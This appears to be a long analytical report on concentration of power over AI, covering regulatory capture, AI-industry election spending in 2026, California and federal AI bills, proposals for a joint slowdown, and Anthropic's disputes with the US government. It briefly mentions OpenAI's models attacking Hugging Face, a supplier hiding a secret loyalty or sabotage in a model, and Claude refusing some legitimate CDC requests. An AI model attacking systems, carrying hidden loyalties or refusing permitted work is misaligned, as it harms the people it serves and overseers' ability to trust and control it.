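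Ending ageing might entrench rulers less than people expect. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Companies don't age as people do, yet few stay large for long, as Stross's figures showed. An immortal ruler or company can still lose to a competitor, so permanence depends mainly on having no competitors.

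Finnveden and colleagues start with an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance, so they show how it might keep that position but not how a company could reach it. They also discuss what is feasible but say little about how likely it is. Still, an institution would not need perfect stability from the start, because it could secure its rule for a few decades and use that time to secure the next few centuries.

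Stability could also protect things most people value, such as basic rights or free elections. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes.

### Hadshar's own counter-arguments

Hadshar considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, but she lists reasons to doubt that it will happen or that people should work on it. Power might remain distributed by default. AI may be less capable than expected, or automating AI research may speed it up so little that no developer gains a lasting lead. Nearly all voters, journalists and people who are powerful today would lose from extreme concentration, so they have good reason to resist it while they can. People who want more power might hesitate to rely on AI whose goals they don't trust.

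Concentration could even reduce other dangers. A single developer would have no competitors to race against and could take more care over safety. A single dominant country would have no other great power to fight. Fewer people could misuse dangerous technology. Hadshar replies that regulation and international agreements might achieve much of this without a monopoly, and that the struggle to become the monopolist could be very dangerous.

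Life under concentrated power might also be comfortable. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to imprison their critics. Hadshar does not find this very persuasive, because such rulers would have no reason to keep their promises. A comfortable outcome could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Other objections concern the remedies. If one developer gained overwhelmingly powerful AI, it might be too late for anyone else to act. Publicising the danger could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or make them try to do it before somebody else did. Stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to take control but easier for officials.

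## Political capture: AI companies' money and influence in the United States

Officials can restrain a company only if they are willing to act against it, and companies spend heavily to influence them. In 2026 the two largest political networks funded by AI companies and investors together spent at least $117 million on US congressional elections. One network wanted light regulation and the other wanted stricter rules.

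### Stigler's theory of regulation

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

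Stigler's explanation is that an industry's gains are concentrated while everyone else's losses are spread thinly. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost some 200 million Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Each lost roughly $25, too little to justify studying oil policy and organising against it. The quotas were worth about $2.5 billion to the industry, which gave it a strong reason to organise. A politician who opposed them could expect little thanks from voters, and the industry would look for a more cooperative successor. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson, who held that compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones.

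The oil industry preferred quotas to a cash subsidy because new refiners would have claimed a share of the cash. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to use it to keep competitors out. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway.

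According to the theory, an industry can fail to get what it wants if its opponents are also rich and well organised. Its biggest companies may not gain the most, because small companies tend to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

### Lobbying, jobs and expertise

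Stigler wrote that an industry must offer a political party "votes and resources". Campaign money is the most visible resource, but a company can have influence without it. The chipmaker Nvidia has no political action committee of its own (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months and built a close relationship with President Donald Trump. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, though none had shipped. In November a scandal involving Huang led members of both parties to push for tighter controls.

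Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*.

Companies can also gain political influence through jobs. Stigler suspected that many legislators are lawyers because a company can reward a politician by hiring his law firm. Today people often worry about staff who move between industry and government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, said they had sold most of their holdings in AI and cryptocurrency. But in July 2025 a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors announced a $22 million investment from Craft, and its press release mentioned Sacks's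 White House role. This does not prove that his investments influenced his advice, but such connections make an adviser's independence hard to judge.

Regulators need information, especially in AI, where companies know far more about their models than officials do. Stigler's article does not discuss this need. Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials discuss), thirteen direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information. The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. The interviews did not measure how much each channel changes policy.

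### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants a single national AI law with light regulation. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports candidates who favour stricter oversight, and Anthropic provided half of the $80 million the group had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

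| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported funds | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

The spending figures and race results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. Other donors spent more. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. Meta planned to put another $65 million into state contests, more than either AI network spent on Congress.

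Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods. It raised a large sum early, supported both Democrats and Republicans, and ran ads about popular subjects such as jobs and immigration, often without mentioning AI. Voters who saw the ads could not easily tell that the sponsor cared mainly about AI regulation.

### New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, helped write the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety requirements on frontier AI companies. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that other committees linked to Anthropic brought the pro-Bores total to $19.26 million and the two sides' combined spending to $27.41 million. Mukunda put the combined figure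 at more than $29 million.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat, by 35 per cent to 39.1. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its main target, but a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher, as NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports. In total, about $18 million went towards electing Lasher and about $19 million towards electing Bores. Leading the Future's $8 million could have decided such a close race, but so could many other factors.

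The victory also gained the industry little in policy, because Lasher had co-sponsored the safety bill that made Bores a target. Fortune (2026) reported soon afterwards that AI companies had received very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

### Did the money work?

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent looks impressive beside Public First's 59 per cent, but Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. A better measure of a committee's effect is

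candidates elected − candidates who would have won without its help.

A high success rate is compatible with Leading the Future having had no effect. Of its 48 candidates, 41 won. If, to use invented probabilities, 38 of them each had a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help and the other ten each had a 40 per cent chance, about 41 would be expected to win anyway (38 × 0.97 + 10 × 0.4).

The competitive races are more informative, and most went badly for the two networks. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. Republicans it supported in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost, although Democrats did well nationally and might have won those seats anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept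 that found only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

Winning candidates did not always adopt their supporters' views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Public First had more committed allies, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and will sit in Congress.

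Campaign money can also influence politicians who never receive any. Bores warned that the attacks on him would deter other lawmakers, as Newsday (2026) reported. Mukunda also argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against someone it dislikes, so it need not win every race. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to propose out of fear.

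By November, however, politicians also had reason to fear voters. Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, said members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters than of the industry's spending. Stigler's theory assumes that most people pay little attention to the favours an industry gets from government, which is no longer a safe assumption about AI.

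The campaign against Bores also caused trouble for its sponsors. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected strongly. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not donate again.

Even so, the money may be useful for blocking legislation, which is much easier than passing it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats, so they will need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat votes yes, and Trump could still veto the bill.

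### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Two California bills show what companies can obtain from legislators. Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026.

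OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Wiener made several changes that Anthropic had asked for, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

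Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which makes large developers disclose safety information and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and that OpenAI said it could "live with it" after the bill passed. Newsom signed it in September. The law does not require outside audits, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

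The companies did not stop California from regulating them, but the second bill was much less demanding than the first, SB 1047. Industry pressure is probably one reason. Newsom also had his own objections, some independent researchers disliked SB 1047, and disclosure is a sensible first step for a government that doesn't yet know which rules would work.

### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike state laws can also ask Congress to override them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

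The White House tried again in March 2026, proposing a framework under which federal law would override state AI laws. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, urged Congress to adopt it, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports. Nonprofits of this kind can run political issue ads without disclosing their donors.

There is a reasonable case for a single national law, because fifty different sets of rules could be expensive to follow, and small companies would find them hardest to manage. But if Congress sets weak requirements and bars states from exceeding them, companies can avoid stricter rules in every state by persuading Congress alone. States can still add protections if the federal requirements are only a minimum.

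After the November elections, the second approach gained ground. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own requirements. Her draft would also expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The industry's preferred override had failed to pass for two years, despite the president's support and tens of millions of dollars in campaign spending.

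### Are warnings of catastrophe a form of capture?

Some critics think AI companies gain influence by exaggerating how dangerous their technology is. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares them with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives instead direct attention to a possible future disaster, which makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem small and suggests that only their companies can control such powerful technology.

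Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. US and European policy papers from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a pause in training new models, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. She then praised the companies' voluntary rules.

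This sequence does not show that the warnings weakened regulation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, placed additional duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models because of the large-scale risks those models might pose. Joy, Bostrom and others with nothing to sell had also warned of such risks for years. Kayser-Bril's argument is stronger as a point about attention, since officials who work on hypothetical superintelligence have less time to deal with biased hiring systems.

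Kayser-Bril thinks warnings help companies escape regulation, but Sacks thinks they help companies obtain it. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that encouraged states to pass laws harmful to start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark answered that the company had supported SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act, and that simple rules could exempt small companies. Different companies might use warnings for different purposes, but the same law cannot both free Anthropic from regulation and burden its competitors with it.

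### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

The argument resumed on 30 November 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier AI companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its five parts:

- companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and not only when they release it
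- government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their release, training or internal use
- outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access much like an employee's
- a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work
- a qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could cross without matching improvements in safety

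Some of this goes beyond SB 1047, which Anthropic had considered too strict before Wiener amended it. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass tougher laws.

Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while companies with many small, customised models cannot. If an audit cost $10 million a year, for example, it would take about 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $45 billion in revenue, but half that of a start-up with $20 million.

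But Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, and a company that can spend $1 billion training a model can also afford a $10 million audit. The regulator's power to block training is a better reason to worry about capture than the cost of audits, because an agency friendly to Anthropic and OpenAI could use that power against a new competitor, much as the airline board kept out new carriers. Amodei had not proposed specific thresholds, so nobody could yet tell which companies they would stop.

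A company with a six-month lead would lose half of it by observing the 90-day waiting period alone. If every rival also had to wait when it reached the same point, the leading company would keep its lead and everyone would have more time for safety work. The leading company therefore has reason to prefer universal rules, even if it sincerely fears an accident.

Before Amodei published the second essay, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had argued that he wanted audits because they would cost Anthropic less than liability for the damage its products cause. Amodei's November outline would preserve civil liability, which answers part of this objection. Liability is also limited, as Joy's essay described, because no company can pay for a large enough disaster. The column's complaint about evaluators is harder to dismiss, because some of Anthropic's investors also fund AI safety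 groups, and a regulator that relied on those groups for expertise might hear too few other views.

Useful safety rules can also favour large companies, as the economist Sam Peltzman argued in response to Stigler (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Drug trials protect patients but cost more than many small innovators can easily afford, and bank regulations introduced after the 2008 crisis drove out smaller banks. Evidence that a rule benefits Anthropic therefore doesn't settle whether the public needs it. Economists call an alliance of sincere campaigners and people who profit from the same rule "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

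*Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, suggests trusting people more if they behave ethically and avoid underhand tactics. This is a reasonable test of character, but an honest executive can still favour a rule that happens to protect the company. It is usually easier to judge the rule itself by asking whom it excludes, whether independent people enforce it, and whether it would still make sense if a competitor had proposed it.

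### The calls for a joint slowdown

The companies' calls for restraint also raise the possibility that they could abuse their power together. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter warning that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He cited AI's growing part in building its successors and the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the general direction.

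Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", since they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could form a cartel. But he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between the two leading competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave a clearer example of acting alone. Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

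Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives can say similar things in public without having made an agreement, and competitors may generally lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. The subscribers therefore need evidence that the companies promised one another to slow down.

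If such a promise existed, a safety motive might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this defence. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

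### How to tell a safety agreement from a cartel

The companies' own enthusiasm reveals little, because competitors can benefit from restraint in either case. They save money on research, and none of them has to worry that another will pull ahead. What matters is how the agreement affects everybody else:

| Feature | Suggests a safety agreement | Suggests a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| What companies limit | Specific dangerous training or uses | Prices, sales or improvements in general |
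| When the limit ends | When a model passes published tests | When the companies choose |
| Who checks compliance | Independent people who can publish what they find | The companies themselves |
| How it treats newcomers | They face the same tests | They cannot enter, or must meet tougher ones |

By these standards, Amodei's proposals look more like a safety agreement than a cartel. They don't cover prices, and the proposed wait has an initial length, although an agency could extend it. But the choice of evaluators and the missing thresholds leave room for abuse. The voluntary accord the laboratories signed at the White House on 29 September is less reassuring, because it relies on them to police themselves.

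In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Amodei was asking for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company can slow down alone, and by November Anthropic had done so to a limited extent, delaying the first stage of training its next model for at least six weeks. The delay didn't depend on competitors agreeing to it, so it raised no obvious antitrust problem, but Anthropic's rivals were not required to wait as well. A law could require them all to wait without leaving the companies to negotiate the terms among themselves.

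## When the state pushes back: Anthropic and the US government in 2026

In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, a frontier AI company, without a new law. In March it excluded the company from military work, and in June it made the company withdraw its two most powerful models. Judges blocked part of the March action and upheld the rest. The June action ended after 19 days.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

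US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can select and attack targets by itself. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so the company was not refusing all military work.

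In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. If he was right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would give Americans little protection from such surveillance.

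Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

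Amodei refused publicly on 26 February but acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

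### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the supply of AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

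| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
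| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction for Anthropic | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts stands |

Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found procedural failures. The law requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but the government's records contained no discussion of any. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider boycott by contractors. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

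In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped Claude from performing some tasks for government users. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" to cover a supplier's effect on a product, whatever the supplier's motive. The majority also allowed Hegseth to stop using Claude entirely instead of reviewing each military use separately.

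The judges disagreed most directly about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's point that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept expanding its business with the company. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. Lin answered that the disputed restrictions had also existed for years without causing alarm, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

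Both timelines are accurate, since Amodei's statement was a business decision and also public criticism. Lin's explanation better fits Michael's memo, which said that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal to sell on the Pentagon's terms explains why the Pentagon would change suppliers, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

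### Could Anthropic have sabotaged its own model?

Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what soldiers asked the model. The government did not rebut this evidence. It then dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

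That is a reasonable worry about any supplier, since testers might miss a secret loyalty. But the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Excluding Anthropic, which states its restrictions openly, does not protect the government from a supplier that hides its intentions.

There was little evidence of actual interference. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Separately, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

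Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit ruling, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive conduct, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review article gives the example of a software company that could be a supply chain risk under the majority's reading because of an ordinary feature, the ability to cut off customers who don't pay.

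Davidson and colleagues propose that suppliers build restrictions into their AI as one safeguard against coups. The ruling also weakens this safeguard, because the Pentagon can now cite such restrictions as a reason to exclude a supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

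### A voluntary framework and two withdrawn models

In an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. These controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners.

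Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using the model. Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models for all users, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans. It restored them on 1 July.

The government's action in June may have been partly another punishment for Anthropic, which it had been fighting in court for three months, but its treatment of OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only motive. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that officials had vetted. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw this as evidence of a broader policy. RANE's *From Laissez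 Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default".

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. The order did not require companies to get permission before selling a model, but the government had removed one company's models from the market and chosen another's first customers. Any company preparing a release now had reason to seek approval first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

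Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. But the Commerce Department relied on export controls instead of the June order, and a court can review an informal request only if somebody challenges it. A company that will soon need officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue.

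The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Without the text, the public cannot tell which models it covers, what would make officials block one, or whether a company can appeal.

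Critics can object to secrecy and inconsistency without claiming that government should never block a model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June system arbitrary but notes that Anthropic wants officials to have the power to stop unsafe releases. Amodei's November proposals would put that power into law with published thresholds, which would probably be better than private requests.

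### Claude in wartime

Trump wrote in February that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. The US-Israeli war on Iran began the next day. The military used Anthropic's models to support its operations, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military had also used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

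Claude reportedly ran in Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps commanders analyse a battlefield and identify targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Officials quoted in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that had been ignored. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

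The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His answer is consistent with the evidence in the California case that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. A military can depend on a company's model without giving the company control over a particular attack, or even knowledge of it.

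Elon Musk had more power over the Ukrainian operation near Crimea than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's use of its model, because his company ran the Starlink network and could withhold coverage at once. Anthropic could not have cut off a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems. It could refuse to provide the next version, but the military would have time to find a replacement.

The Pentagon replaced Claude, at least for its most sensitive work. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the February break, and the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 20 November Michael said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Its dependence on Anthropic had lasted months, but it still relied on other private suppliers.

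Countries without their own leading AI companies have fewer alternatives. Poland agreed in November to pay about $300 million to use Maven for five years. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that its defence minister said no European supplier could match the system, but that Poland would keep the servers and data and hold "all the keys". The newsletter points out that having the servers doesn't determine who updates the software or how Poland could leave. France, by contrast, announced in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier.

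### Does the state still hold the decisive powers?

The events of June support the view that it does. The government removed Anthropic's best models from the market within three days of Fable 5's launch, and no company has comparable power over the government. In the Pentagon dispute, the government could exclude Anthropic and threaten it with criminal penalties, while Anthropic's main options were to refuse, sue and appeal to the public.

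But Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms. The state could take business away from the company more easily than it could make it cooperate. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force cooperation but never did. Even if he had obtained the existing model, the government would still have needed Anthropic's researchers, who could have resigned, to build a better one.

Anthropic also survived the exclusion. It estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. Yet its public offering in November raised about $81.3 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

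Lin blocked the wider boycott after a month, so the government's threats were not fully tested. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, also do business with the military. If Hegseth's order had stood and they had obeyed it, Anthropic might have lost the computers it needs to operate. The government could probably have crippled the company if the courts had allowed the boycott.

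A company can lose a dispute with one government department and remain valuable to others, as Anthropic did. In April, while Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos Preview, White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. In May, Michael distinguished this work from the military dispute, calling Mythos "a separate national security moment".

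### Can a company's refusal check the state?

Anthropic's refusal kept its model out of two uses, at least under its contract, but could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those uses with another company's model. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

Suppose that the military needs one willing supplier out of *n*, and that each supplier independently refuses with probability *q*. The chance that all of them refuse is

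*q*^*n*

If each company has a 50 per cent chance of refusing a military request, the chance that every supplier refuses falls from 50 per cent with one supplier to about 6 per cent with four. If fear of losing government business lowers each company's chance of refusal to 20 per cent, the chance that all four refuse is less than 0.2 per cent. Punishing one company can therefore make refusal a weaker check on the military across the industry.

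Employees and companies influence one another's decisions to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the government could find it harder to replace engineers who refuse together than a single company that refuses. Competition still discourages such refusals, even though it helps protect the public from a monopoly.

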